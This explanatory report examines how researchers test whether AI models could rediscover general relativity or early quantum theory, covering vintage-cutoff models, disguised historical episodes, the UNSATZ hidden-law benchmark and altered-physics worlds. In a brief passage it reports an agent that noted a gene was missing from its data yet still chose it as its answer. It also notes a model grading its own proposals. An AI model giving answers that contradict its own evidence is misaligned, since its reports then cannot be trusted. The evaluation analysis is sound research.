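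The left side describes the curvature of space and time, and the right side describes the energy and momentum in them. Each index stands for one of four dimensions and the order of the indices doesn't matter, so the equation is shorthand for ten equations. Einstein and Grossmann had almost the correct left side by 1913, but they rejected it because they wrongly concluded that it didn't reduce to Newton's law where gravity is weak. Correcting this mistake took two years.

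A tester can check how far a model has gone beyond the 1911 papers by asking how much the sun bends starlight that passes its edge. From the equivalence principle alone, Einstein derived in 1911:

angle = 2*GM*/(*c*²*R*) ≈ 0.88 arcseconds

Here *M* and *R* are the sun's mass and radius, and an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree. Einstein got 0.83 using the figures of the time. The finished theory doubles the angle to 1.75 arcseconds because space is curved as well as time. A model that answers 0.88 may only be repeating the 1911 paper. An answer of 1.75 would mean the model had found the rest of the theory or later text had leaked into its training data.

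None of the main vintage models has the right cutoff for testing whether a model could rediscover general relativity. GPT-1900's is too early, while TypewriterLM and the oldest Ranke-4B model include text up to the end of 1913, after Einstein and Grossmann's paper. An English corpus would also contain little of the work in the table, most of which appeared in German, French or Italian. A real test of the idea behind general relativity should use a cutoff at the end of 1906, before Einstein published the equivalence principle.

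In the 1901 version, too, the training text would contain much of the answer. By then the failure to detect the ether was well known, Lorentz and George FitzGerald had proposed that moving objects contract, and Joseph Larmor had published equations very close to those of special relativity. The text would also contain strong criticism of absolute time, alongside the assumption itself. Ernst Mach had called absolute time a useless metaphysical idea in 1883, and an English translation appeared in 1893. In 1898 Henri Poincaré argued that we have no direct sense of whether two distant events happen at once. These criticisms count against 虎嗅网's claim that a language model could not get further because it takes its standards of what is reasonable from old text, in which time is absolute.

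Once someone accepts that light has the same speed for every observer, the slowing of clocks follows quickly. Imagine a clock that ticks each time a flash of light crosses the distance *L* between two mirrors. At rest, a tick takes *L*/*c*. If the clock moves sideways at speed *v*, the light has to travel along a diagonal, and the time *t* for one tick satisfies:

(*ct*)² = *L*² + (*vt*)²

*t* = (*L*/*c*) ÷ √(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

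A clock moving at 60% of the speed of light takes 1.25 times as long to tick, as measured by a stationary observer. A talented schoolchild could do this calculation, so a prompt that states that light has the same speed for every observer leaves the model very little to discover.

Quantum theory differs because much of its evidence came after 1900. Philipp Lenard published his key measurements of the photoelectric effect in 1902, Ernest Rutherford found the atomic nucleus in 1911, and the quantum mechanics of 1925 and 1926 drew on many more experiments. A model trained on text from before 1900 might work out that energy comes in fixed amounts, but it could not get to quantum mechanics unless testers supplied the next 25 years of experimental results.

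### GPT-1900's answers

Michael Hla nonetheless tried to get GPT-1900 to rediscover quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. Hla trained the pre-1900 base model further on physics texts, then used reinforcement learning with a modern language model as the judge. The test prompts listed experimental observations and the assumptions the model should doubt.

GPT-1900 usually failed but occasionally gave an interesting answer, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a newspaper report that draws on an article in *Nature*. For the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal, GPT-1900 suggested that the light breaks up into a great many independent pulses. Hla also reports that it described light as made of definite quantities of energy and suggested that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent.

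The answer about pulses resembles Einstein's explanation of 1905, in which light delivers its energy in separate packets, or quanta. But Einstein also stated how much energy each packet has:

energy of a freed electron = *h*ν − *W*

Here ν is the frequency of the light, *h* is a constant, and *W* is the energy needed to escape the metal. For sodium, *W* is about 2.3 electronvolts (a very small unit of energy). Violet light has packets of about 3.1 electronvolts, so the electrons it frees have up to 0.8 electronvolts left over. Red light has packets of about 1.9 electronvolts, so it frees no electrons, however bright it is. "Independent pulses" doesn't explain any of this. A tester could easily check whether the model had the rest of the idea by asking what happens when the light gets brighter and what happens when its frequency rises.

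The model may also have picked up the phrase from its training text. In the late 1890s George Stokes argued that the newly discovered X-rays were a rapid succession of independent pulses in the ether. Stokes was describing waves, not packets of energy, but a model that had read about his theory could easily use the same words for light. The chat version of GPT-1900 with extra training on pre-1905 texts had a closer source in J. J. Thomson's *Electricity and Matter* (1904), which suggested that a wave of light might have its energy concentrated in specks. Searching the corpus for both sources would be a good next step.

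The answer about gravity is even weaker evidence because, according to 张, Hla's prompt included the elevator thought experiment, a later form of Einstein's idea about the falling person. Someone in a sealed lift that accelerates through empty space sees dropped objects hit the floor, just as they would on earth. A model given this description only has to state what the two situations have in common. Newton had also shown in 1687 that objects with the same acceleration move relative to one another as if they weren't accelerating. Einstein's new step was to extend this from moving objects to everything, including light. A better question would be what happens to a beam of light that crosses the lift. While the light crosses, the floor accelerates upward, so the beam appears to curve, and by the equivalence principle gravity must bend light too.

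Naming the assumptions to doubt is another large hint, and may give away the hardest part of the discovery. Adding irrelevant assumptions to the prompt is a useful control. If the model rejects them as readily as the right one, it's following the instruction to doubt rather than drawing a conclusion from the observations.

The base model preferred classical terms, as we should expect after training on classical physics. The observations may still have had an effect. If a classical ending is 40 times as likely as a quantum one without the observations in the prompt, but only 10 times as likely with them, the observations have moved the model two bits toward the quantum answer, even though it would still write the classical one.

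Reinforcement learning makes the later answers harder to interpret because, as with talkie, a modern judge can pass on knowledge from after the model's period. Each good-or-bad mark can supply up to one bit of information, so 10,000 marks could supply far more than is needed to state the idea of a light quantum. The judge's influence may be harmless if the training problems are unrelated to the test, but the model could still learn that bold statements about discrete quantities and rejected assumptions earn good marks.

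Hla concludes that GPT-1900 is probably repeating plausible words, and that seems right. We can also learn very little from its failures, because it is such a weak model.

### Did the idea come from the data?

Some researchers argue that a much larger model would fail too. Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, bases this argument on the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's three kinds of inference. In deduction, we apply a known rule to a case. If all stones fall at the same rate, this stone will too. In induction, we infer the rule from many cases, by dropping a lot of stones. In abduction, we propose a new idea to explain a surprising result, such as the fact that all stones fall at the same rate.

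Zahavy argues that training changes a model only where its predictions are wrong, and Newton's theory of gravity was hardly ever wrong. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that a body's weight is proportional to its resistance to acceleration, and the only known anomaly was in Mercury's orbit. A system that learned by fitting data would therefore have made almost no errors that could lead it to replace Newton's theory. Deduction couldn't have supplied the new principles either, because it needs principles to start from. Einstein found the equivalence principle by imagining what it feels like to fall. A language model has no body or senses, so it can't do this, and he concludes that it cannot make the "jump".

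The discrepancy in Mercury's orbit supports the claim about data. The orbit slowly turns, and 43 arcseconds of that turning per century had no explanation. Mercury circles the sun about 415 times a century, or 538 million arcseconds, so the discrepancy was about 8 parts in 100 million of its motion.

A small change to Newton's law was also a much simpler way to remove the discrepancy. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall proposed that gravity weakens with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. If the power is 2 + δ and δ is small, the orbit turns by about πδ radians per revolution, so Hall only had to choose δ to match the observations. A system that looked for the shortest description of Mercury's motion would probably have done the same. Later work on the moon's orbit ruled the idea out. Hall's proposal is a good example of Zahavy's point that fitting data leads to patches, though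 it slightly corrects Zahavy's claim that scientists did not question Newton's theory.

An experiment that 张 describes also supports Zahavy's view. Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues trained a model on simulated planetary systems that all followed Newton's laws. The model learned something about how the planets move, but when the team looked for the law of gravity it was using, they found a different wrong law for each system.

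However, that model had only seen orbits, while a vintage model learns from what physicists wrote. They wrote often about Mercury's unexplained 43 arcseconds, so this tiny discrepancy was prominent in the text. They also wrote about a more serious conflict between Newton's gravity, which acts instantly at any distance, and special relativity, in which no influence can travel faster than light. Poincaré was already looking for a law of gravity that would respect this limit in 1905. Zahavy accepts that a modern system could find such contradictions, but thinks it still couldn't choose the right principles to resolve them.

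Zahavy also accepts that a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity if given the physical assumptions Einstein had in 1915. The equivalence principle was in print by 1911, so a model could pass Hassabis's test without making the jump Zahavy considers impossible. Passing would be an extraordinary achievement in mathematics and physics, but it would hardly count against Zahavy's argument.

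The weakest part of the argument is the claim that abduction needs bodily experience. Einstein's account of the falling person is good evidence of how he found the principle, but it doesn't show that there is no other way to find it.

### Getting there without the lift

*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) collects several objections to Zahavy on this point. In one, Farmer argues that some discoveries consist of recognising that two separately developed ideas are the same. The equivalence principle may be an example. Physicists had one concept of mass for how strongly gravity pulls a body and another for how much the body resists a push, and the two always had the same value. Someone could notice this coincidence in a textbook and ask whether it had a cause.

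Another objection comes from Zheng-Xin, who points out that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by a different and largely deductive route. Feynman started from special relativity and quantum field theory, which didn't exist in 1911. But we can follow much the same route with the older idea of a field, a quantity with a value at every point in space, by trying the simplest kinds of field in turn:

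- **One number at each point (a scalar field).** This can make masses attract each other. Gunnar Nordström developed a theory of this type in 1912 and 1913.
- **A direction and a size (a vector field), as in electromagnetism.** Like charges repel, so masses would repel too. James Clerk Maxwell had already run into this difficulty in the 1860s.
- **A table of numbers (a tensor field).** Masses attract, and light bends. The field itself has energy, which must also produce gravity, and including this effect consistently leads to Einstein's equations.

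The table compares the predictions of several theories, in arcseconds. The figure for Mercury is the extra turning of its orbit per century.

| Theory | Mercury | Starlight at the sun's edge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nordström's scalar theory, 1913 | −7 | 0 |
| Einstein and Grossmann, 1913 | 18 | 0.88 |
| Tensor field, leaving out gravity's own energy | 57 | 1.75 |
| General relativity, 1915 | 43 | 1.75 |

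Only the figure for Mercury was available in 1911, since nobody measured the bending of starlight until the eclipse of 1919. But that figure is enough to pick out general relativity from this list. A system with a 1911 corpus could in principle have tested each candidate and found the one that gives 43 arcseconds per century, without Einstein's thought experiment about a lift.

This makes the discovery look easier than it was. The physicists who worked out the tensor route in the 1950s and 1960s already knew where it would end, and the calculations are long. A reader in 1911 also couldn't be sure that a theory of gravity should explain the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, because Hugo von Seeliger had proposed in 1906 that dust near the sun caused it, and many astronomers found this convincing. So the evidence published by 1911 made general relativity a strong candidate for anyone who could write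 it down, but didn't prove it.

Balani and Panda's own counterexample is Max Planck, who introduced the quantum in 1900. Physicists wanted to know how much light a hot object gives off at each frequency. In Balani and Panda's account, classical physics predicted an impossible, infinite total, and Planck avoided this by assuming that matter exchanges energy with light only in units of *h*ν. He didn't need bodily experience to do this, so embodiment can't be essential to abduction.

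That conclusion holds, but the history is wrong in a way that matters. Planck wasn't trying to avoid an infinity. The "ultraviolet catastrophe" became a well-known problem only later, and Paul Ehrenfest gave it that name in 1911. Planck was responding to new data. At the time the best formula was Wilhelm Wien's, in which the brightness at frequency ν and temperature *T* is proportional to:

ν³ ÷ e^(*h*ν/*kT*)

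Here *k* is another constant. In October 1900 Heinrich Rubens and Ferdinand Kurlbaum found that the formula failed badly for long-wavelength infrared light. Planck soon found one that fitted:

ν³ ÷ (e^(*h*ν/*kT*) − 1)

The only change is the −1, which makes almost no difference at high frequencies. But at a wavelength of 51 micrometres and a temperature of 1,500 °C, it makes the predicted brightness nearly seven times as high. Planck then spent several weeks looking for a physical reason for the formula and found that it followed if he counted energy in units of *h*ν.

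Planck began by fitting a formula to measurements, which computers do well, although Balani and Panda write that there was "no dataset to compress". He then looked for an explanation, with the formula as a clear target. His work is a more hopeful example for machines than Einstein's, and it would make a good test. A tester could give a vintage model Wien's formula and the new measurements, and see whether it finds the −1. The tester could then give it Planck's formula and ask what assumption about energy would produce it. Planck used Ludwig Boltzmann's method of counting arrangements of energy, which had been in print since 1877.

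Balani and Panda think that language models lack a penalty for being wrong. Planck would have suffered for keeping a theory that failed, whereas a language model with fixed weights loses nothing by being wrong, so nothing forces it to give up a rule. They point to results in which a model's accuracy fell from 100% to 17% as causal questions got harder, while the spread of probabilities over its possible answers hardly changed, meaning that its confidence did not fall with its accuracy.

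This weakness would matter in a search for new theories, but it doesn't show that errors need physical consequences. An ordinary program can test a set of assumptions, find a contradiction and discard one of the assumptions, using no more energy than any other calculation of the same length. Reinforcement learning also gives errors consequences, because it changes the model's weights. A model needs a reliable way to detect its errors, and a program that checks its work could provide one.

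### New ideas and good ones

Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, don't think creativity is the problem. As evidence, they cite an OpenAI model that combined techniques from two fields of mathematics to disprove Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry.

They divide discoveries in physics into new solutions or predictions, new equations or laws, and new mathematical frameworks or principles, such as calculus and general relativity. By July 2026, they write, AI had made discoveries of the first two types but none of the third. That doesn't tell us much, because capable AI has existed for only a few years and new frameworks are rare. If physicists produce ten in a century, we should expect only 0.3 in any three years, and the chance of seeing none is about 74%. Tests on past discoveries are useful partly because researchers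 can run them without waiting for a new discovery.

Shalyt and colleagues argue that the hard part is judging which new ideas deserve years of work. A system can easily produce a thousand unusual principles, but it has to estimate how much effort each would take to develop and whether it would lead to anything testable. Scientists rarely write down how they make these judgements, so there is little text for a model to learn from. Shalyt and colleagues add that training pulls language models toward the consensus of a field, while a revolutionary idea looks wrong to most of the field at first.

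Einstein's progress between 1913 and 1915 shows how difficult the judgement can be. His 1913 theory gave 18 arcseconds for Mercury instead of 43, and its equations were long and had no clear geometric meaning. A sensible referee might have advised him to give up the whole approach. The approach was right and only the equations were wrong, but the referee could not have worked that out from the figure of 18.

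Shalyt and colleagues propose a system that tries out temporary principles, works out their consequences with algebra software, and revises them when they contradict each other or the data. Such a system could search through a list of scalar, vector and tensor fields, but someone or something would still need to suggest the list.

They also discuss Hassabis's 1911 test and Hla's attempt at a similar one, and suggest that failures could be informative too. If AI systems could rediscover old theories but not find new ones, the reason might be that the remaining theories of physics are too complicated or too hard to test, not that the systems lack some ability. Drawing that inference would require models that can pass the historical tests, and GPT-1900 is far from passing them.

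In 张's report, Mullainathan calls the Erdős result a genuine conceptual advance, because the AI introduced some small new abstractions and didn't just search through every possibility. But Mullainathan says the result built on ideas already in the mathematical literature, unlike Einstein's leap. The difference may be smaller than this suggests, because much of general relativity was in print by 1911.

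Mullainathan proposes judging AI systems on how simple their theories are and how much they explain, as well as on how well they predict. Hall's adjusted law and general relativity both give 43 arcseconds for Mercury. Hall had to choose a number to get that result, while Einstein's equations gave it without any adjustment and also predicted how much the sun would bend starlight.

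## How can the question be tested without a historical corpus?

GPT-1900 reasons so poorly that its failures are hard to interpret. Researchers can avoid this difficulty by testing a strong modern model on problems whose answers it can't simply recall from training. They have disguised real discoveries, invented systems with hidden laws, and written problems in which the laws of physics are different.

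### Taking the names away

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a small test based on disguised episodes from the history of science. The test gave an open-weight OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters two rival explanations and required it to pick the "reinterpretation", a change that keeps a theory's predictions but removes some of its structure. Relativity is the standard example, because it dropped the ether from Lorentz's theory.

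Another episode concerned the 1998 finding that distant supernovae looked fainter than expected. The rival explanations were dark energy, which speeds up the expansion of the universe, and grey dust that dims the light. A third concerned an alloy Dan Shechtman had found, with a symmetry that no crystal was supposed to have. Linus Pauling argued that it was several ordinary crystals grown together. The other two episodes were made up as controls.

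The model received each episode in three versions. The "named" version used the real terms. The "blind" version replaced every name with a meaningless label but kept the figures for how well each explanation fitted the data. The "bare" version removed those figures too. The table gives the percentage of correct choices in 12 trials of each version of each episode, where guessing scores 50%.

| Episode | Named | Blind | Bare |
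| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67 | 42 | 50 |
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Quasicrystals or ordinary crystals | 100 | 50 | 42 |
| Two made-up episodes | 83 | 25 | 38 |
| All 60 trials | 87 | 48 | 53 |

The model got relativity right even when it was disguised, because the formula contains 1/√(1 − *v*²), which is recognisable whatever letters are used. On the other episodes, the model was right in only 17 of 48 blind trials and 20 of 48 bare ones. The overall scores near 50% therefore average one perfect result with several poor ones. Twelve repeats of one question also provide much less evidence than twelve different questions, so the test effectively has only five data points.

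The paper concludes that, on these episodes, the model behaved as though it was recalling the answer rather than judging. But its score on the made-up episodes, which it presumably hadn't read about, also fell from 83% to 25% when the names were removed. The names must have helped in some other way, perhaps by indicating what each part of a theory was for.

Disguising a question can even make it impossible to answer. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a question about solar eclipses in which a program had replaced "Earth" and "Sun" with numbered labels, so nobody could tell which answer was right. Before attributing a lower score to lost recall, a tester should check that an expert can still solve the disguised version.

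*LLM-ACES* (2026) avoids some of this difficulty by giving the model measurements and asking it to find the equations behind them. The task became harder when generic labels such as *x*₀ and *x*₁ replaced the variables' names, which suggests the model relied partly on recall. Before the renaming, the method exactly recovered 31 of 120 equations from one well-known collection and 17 of 63 from another. The paper takes this as a sign of recall, but it is weaker evidence than the effect of renaming, because a method that worked out the equations from the data would also recover them exactly.

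Hiding names can also improve a model's reasoning. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, gave agents based on Claude 18 questions about data from individual cells. The agents answered 95% correctly with the data and 83% without any data. For one run, the researchers deleted the gene PECAM1 from the files. The agent reported that the gene was missing, then chose it anyway as "the only option left".

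Zhang and Li also reversed the evidence in the files so that it supported a different answer. On ten tasks about genes, the agents followed the reversed evidence in 58% of runs when they could see the genes' names, and in 93% when they couldn't. Evidently the agents could read the data, but what they remembered about the genes interfered. Hiding the names may have helped here because the files contained everything needed for the answer.

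### Taking the solution away

In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues (2025) gave models research problems with the solutions removed and asked the models to solve them. An early abstract by Mishra and colleagues described turning landmark discoveries into conceptual puzzles that left out the terms of their field. The full study uses more ordinary material, 1,214 papers accepted in 2025 by ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

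A language model rewrote each abstract to state the problem without the solution. Another model proposed a solution, and critics sent it back for revision until they accepted it. The strongest model tested, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, produced a workable proposal for 70% to 74% of the problems, depending on the critic, but its proposal matched the published solution for only 17% to 19%.

GPT-OSS-120B was also the main judge, so it graded its own proposals. When a Qwen model judged instead, GPT-OSS-120B's success rate rose from 74% to 84%, and that of a weaker model, Mistral-24B, rose from about 35% to about 50%. The share of matches hardly changed. The measured success rate therefore depends heavily on the judge, and nobody built or tested the proposals.

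Mishra and colleagues argue that many successes with few matches to the published method are evidence of problem-solving rather than recall. But a model can also recall a standard method that differs from the published one. In one example, the published paper borrowed an idea from research on the brain, while the models suggested well-known statistical methods.

Two models independently worked out that a certain kind of memory network should store hierarchies in a curved space, as the published paper had done. Neither found the published solution to a problem about making AI agents faster, which came from processor design. A processor saves time by starting on work that it will probably need, and agents can do the same. The models instead proposed storing earlier results and speeding up the code.

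This design still relies on a knowledge cutoff, but a very recent one. All the models had cutoffs before the conference's submission deadline, though some of the papers may already have been online by then. In a separate comparison using problems from the 2026 conference, twenty AI researchers compared the model's proposals with published solutions without knowing which was which. When they had a preference, they chose the model's proposal as the better solution 73.5% of the time, but they often disagreed with one another.

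### Worlds with hidden laws

Tests built from real papers always leave some doubt about whether the model was trained on those papers. *UNSATZ* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) removes most of that doubt because a program generates its problems from private random seeds. Its benchmark has 80 simulated systems, or "worlds", from 20 areas such as ecology, chemical reactions and waves.

The name UNSATZ plays on "ansatz", a physicist's word for the trial form of a solution. For example, a physicist might guess that the distance an object falls equals a constant times time squared, then use measurements to find the constant. Many benchmarks give the model the form, or at least the list of variables. In UNSATZ, the model has to decide which quantities exist, including hidden ones, and how they affect one another.

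A model chooses experiments within a limited budget and writes its theory as a short program. The benchmark's software then finds the best values for the theory's constants, so the model can't fail because of bad arithmetic. The theory must then predict the results of experiments the model never saw, with more extreme starting conditions, new interventions and longer runs. In the 64 worlds without built-in randomness, a theory passes if its average error is less than a tenth of the system's variation, even on the hardest group of tests.

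OpenAI's GPT 6 Astra solved 48 of the 80 worlds and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38. Seven other models each solved between 17 and 24. On the 64 worlds without randomness, GPT solved 39 and Claude 31, while nine conventional methods together solved 14, even with several tries.

#### One world in detail

In one ecology world, the model can measure two populations and set the rate at which nutrients flow in. It isn't told that there are two hidden resources. Each population lives on a different resource, which the other population uses up. The populations never affect each other directly, so a theory in which they harm each other directly would be wrong.

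An experiment can distinguish an effect through the food supply from direct competition. If the model holds the second population at a high level, an effect through food would slow the first population's growth gradually as the food runs down, while direct competition would slow it immediately. The table shows how GPT used its budget of 243 units.

| Purchase | Price | Number | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
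| Standard run | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Run with chosen starting populations | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Sudden addition to a population | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Population held at a fixed level | 8 | 4 | 32 |
| Changed nutrient flow | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Run over a wider range | 14 | 4 | 56 |
| Reading of a hidden quantity | 15 | 7 | 105 |
| Total | | 25 | 242 |

The readings of hidden quantities took the largest share. A request for a hidden quantity that doesn't exist returns nothing, and GPT used this to establish that there were exactly two. It then compared theories with one and two resources and submitted one with two. For the first resource, *r*, its equation was:

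rate of change of *r* = *A* × nutrient flow − (*h* + *vx* + *pz*) × *r*

Here *x* and *z* are the two populations, and the other letters are constants. The equation wrongly has both populations using up the same resource. But its predictions had an error of 0.091, just under the limit of 0.1, so GPT passed.

This was typical. Of the 230 theories that passed across all nine models, 224 contained different terms from the true equations, and 25 had the wrong number of hidden quantities. Some of these may be equivalent ways of writing the same law, but "solved" means that a theory predicts well, whether or not it describes the actual system.

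#### Wrong theories or too little data?

The nine models failed 490 times. Ji and colleagues knew the true equations, so they could check whether the model had collected enough data in each case. They fitted the true equations, with the constants left blank, to the experiments the model had run.

The fitted equations passed the hidden tests in 268 cases (55%). In another 180, they passed only if the software started from the true values of the constants, so the data were sufficient but the constants were hard to find. The data were insufficient in 42 cases.

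The team also swapped data between models in worlds that GPT had solved. GPT's theory, fitted to a failed model's data, passed 193 times out of 210. The failed model's theory, fitted to GPT's data, passed only 11 times out of 197. This comparison is especially convincing because it doesn't use the true equations. The failed models had mostly run good enough experiments but drawn the wrong theory from them.

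One failure in another ecology world shows how this can happen. DeepSeek v4.1 Flash revised its theory and cut the error on the data it already had by 76%, but its error on the hidden tests rose from 0.29 to 126. At the lowest nutrient flow, the new equation for a population *b* was:

rate of change of *b* = −0.427*b* + 0.441*b*²

The population shrinks when *b* is below 0.427 ÷ 0.441, or about 0.97, and grows without limit above that. None of DeepSeek's runs at that flow had gone above 0.97, so the theory looked excellent. One more experiment with a larger population would have exposed the mistake.

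Ji and colleagues also repeated 18 worlds with four of the models, this time letting them measure every quantity. The models still succeeded in only 17 of 72 attempts, compared with 8 when some quantities were hidden. In a network of twelve connected parts, GPT and DeepSeek both found all sixteen connections, but DeepSeek failed because it wrongly treated their effects as proportional to the differences between the parts.

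#### How new are these worlds?

A randomly generated set of equations is almost certainly not in the training data, although its ingredients are. In 12 of the 20 areas, the program also rejected any candidate that matched one of 300 named laws. Such matches were rare, at about one in 20,000 candidates from two of the generators.

The models still get some help from familiar science. The instructions for the ecology world describe it as a microcosm and mention that "resource conditions may affect the dynamics", which would remind an ecologist of standard models of food and consumers. To reduce such hints, Yuh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models*, combined invented laws with disguise. On three of their four sets of simulated problems, they renamed the variables and withheld the task description.

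A more basic limit is that the benchmark supplies the language for writing a theory. This language can express 362 of the 368 named models that the team tried, but a scientist sometimes has to find the right mathematics first, as Einstein did when he turned to the geometry of curved spaces.

### Physics with a different law

Training gives a model very strong expectations about how stones fall, but no particular reason to expect one law over another in an invented ecosystem. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) examined whether models could set those expectations aside in three imaginary worlds.

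In the first world, force equals mass times velocity (*F* = *mv*) instead of mass times acceleration, so a steady push gives a steady speed and an object stops the moment the push ends. The second follows Aristotle's physics, in which heavier bodies fall faster and every substance moves toward its natural place. In the third, called Decay World, every directly measurable quantity loses 1% of its value each second.

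The models never saw these rules. They read 10 to 12 observations in everyday language and had to work out the rules themselves, without using banned words such as "acceleration", "energy" and "Newton". Each test then had four stages:

1. Find a small set of rules that explains the observations.
2. Rewrite the rules so that someone else could apply them.
3. Predict what happens in new situations.
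4. Review the earlier answers for mistakes.

Each stage ran in a new session that contained only the model's earlier written answers. Zhang fixed the marking criteria in advance. To pass, a model had to get through the first three stages without a failure. In the first two worlds, its rules also had to be well organised. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made five attempts per world.

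| World | Claude | GPT | Gemini | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *F* = *mv* | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotle's physics | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
| Decay World | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

The totals are somewhat harsh. In the *F* = *mv* world, GPT gave correct rules and predictions in all five attempts, but three were marked as failures only because the rules were repetitive or badly organised. Without the requirement for concise, well-organised rules, its total would be 9 of 15. Gemini's failures were more serious, because in four attempts it used Newton's law even though the observations contradicted that law.

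Claude also brought modern physics into the Aristotelian world. It called some bodies "denser", although density was a banned concept, and described objects speeding up, which was not in any of the observations. Underwood and colleagues found the same kind of anachronism in GPT-4o's imitations of old prose. A model trained on later physics has trouble reasoning without it, even when the test includes no dates.

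In Decay World, the models made 60 numerical predictions. All had the right direction, but 23 had the wrong size. The first of these results isn't very impressive in a world where everything shrinks. The wrong sizes mostly came from treating energy as the thing that decays. For example, one observation describes a weight on a spring that swings 10 cm at first and 3.7 cm after 100 seconds, which fits the rule:

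10 × 0.99^100 ≈ 3.7 cm

A spring's energy depends on the square of the swing. If the energy fell by 1% a second, the swing would shrink only half as fast:

10 × 0.99^50 ≈ 6.0 cm

However, the rule of Decay World is inconsistent. If both sides of a square shrink by 1%, its area shrinks by nearly 2%, so lengths and areas can't both lose 1% a second. Other quantities that depend on one another have the same problem. Some of the 23 errors may come from a model using ordinary physics to connect such quantities, which is reasonable in a world where the rest of mechanics is supposed to work normally.

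The models were poor at finding their own mistakes. In 22 of the 30 attempts that contained an error in the first three stages, the review reported none. The two automatic judges, GPT and Claude, also made mistakes. A person settled the cases where they disagreed, and agreed more often with GPT in the Aristotelian world but with Claude in the other two. In Decay World, the GPT judge sometimes reported a banned word that wasn't in the model's answer.

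Five attempts per model are too few to rank the three models reliably. The models are also older than the best ones in UNSATZ, so their scores are a poor guide to what the strongest models could do by December 2026.

### What each design gives up

No design offers a strong model, certain ignorance and a real discovery all at once. The table compares them with a historical cutoff.

| Design | Model | Ignorance of the answer | Realism | Who chose the question |
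| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Historical cutoff | weak so far | good, apart from leaks | a real discovery with the evidence of its time | someone who knows the outcome |
| Disguised episode | any modern model | none, if it sees through the disguise | a real choice, stripped of context | someone who knows the outcome |
| Solution removed | modern, with a recent cutoff | fairly good | a real research problem, but no experiments | the scientists who wrote the paper |
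| Invented world | the strongest available | very good | a simulation | a random generator |
| Altered physics | the strongest available | good, but real physics interferes | a short list of clear observations | the designer |

The interference in altered physics makes it more like a historical discovery, because physicists in 1911 were also strongly committed to an older theory. But Mercury's orbit differed only slightly from that theory's predictions, whereas every attempt in the *F* = *mv* world began with a page of observations that clearly contradicted Newton. The historical problem would probably be much harder for a model that fails there, and success would be only weak evidence that a model could have replaced Newton's theory.

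When a model fails in an invented world, the tester can check whether it had enough evidence to succeed. Ji and colleagues could do this for every failure by fitting the true equations to the data. When a vintage model fails, it's often unclear whether the old text contained enough evidence. A modern model trained without the documents on one subject would be a compromise. It would have real science to rediscover and would reason better than a vintage model, but the tester would still have to find out what the remaining text implied.

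The choice of question can also reveal part of the answer. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) points out that people who design a rediscovery test know what they are looking for and may, even unconsciously, build that knowledge into the code or the way they represent the data. Keeping the target secret from the developers, as in the Einstein test, doesn't solve this, because the testers still have to write the prompt.

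Generating worlds at random avoids favouring a particular answer, though people decided what the generator could produce. Ji and colleagues also kept a world only if its budget allowed enough data to fit the true equations, so a model in UNSATZ is guaranteed a solution within reach, which the physicists of 1911 were not.

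## What does a success or a failure prove?

A vintage model may fail to find general relativity because it is too small, or because the books of its time didn't contain enough information. If it succeeds, it may have reasoned well, or a page from 1920 may have slipped into its training data. A tester can tell these explanations apart, but mostly by planning for them before the test.

### Rival explanations and their controls

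| Result | Rival explanation | Control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failure | The model is too small | Train several sizes on the same text |
| Failure | The text is scarce or badly transcribed | Put clean copies of the key passages in the prompt |
| Failure | Post-training was weak | Train the model on old problems unrelated to the target, or measure the base model's probabilities |
| Failure | The evidence isn't in the record | Ask an expert to derive the result from documents of the time |
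| Success | Later text leaked in | Search the corpus, and repeat the test with a much earlier cutoff |
| Success | The prompt contained hints | Write similar prompts for ideas that turned out to be false |
| Success | The judge was lenient | Fix the criteria in advance and hide which answers came from the model |
| Success | The tester picked the best of many answers | Fix the number of attempts and publish every answer |
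| Success | The tester chose the target with hindsight | Choose targets before training, and include failed ideas |

Missing evidence is the hardest of these to check. The UNSATZ team could fit the true equations to a model's data, but nobody can fit equations to a library of texts. As the nearest equivalent, a physicist could write out a full derivation and cite a document from before the cutoff for every premise. If the derivation needs a later measurement, missing evidence is enough to explain the model's failure. If the physicist can complete it, the evidence was in print, though the physicist had the advantage of knowing the result in advance.

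Bilder (2025), in *AI Like It's 1930*, proposed that researchers try to recreate later breakthroughs with a pre-1930 model, using prompts that contain no information, terms or ideas from after the cutoff. A word list can keep out later terms, but later ideas are much harder to exclude. For example, the question "Why would a man falling from a roof feel no weight?" uses only old words but gives away the equivalence principle.

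When testers choose a problem whose answer they already know, a model can pass because its usual response happens to suit that problem. In 1846 Le Verrier explained irregularities in the motion of Uranus with an unseen planet, and astronomers found Neptune. In 1859 he explained irregularities in Mercury's motion with unseen matter near the sun, but that matter didn't exist. A model that always proposes a new planet would pass the Uranus test, while one that always doubts the law of gravity would pass the Mercury test. A tester needs both cases to find out whether the model has any judgement.

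### How far one result should move belief

Take the hypothesis that a large enough model could infer some discovery from the text of its time. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a test result on the odds that this is true:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the result if true ÷ chance of the result if false)

All the numbers in this table are invented. Each row starts from even odds, or a belief of 50%.

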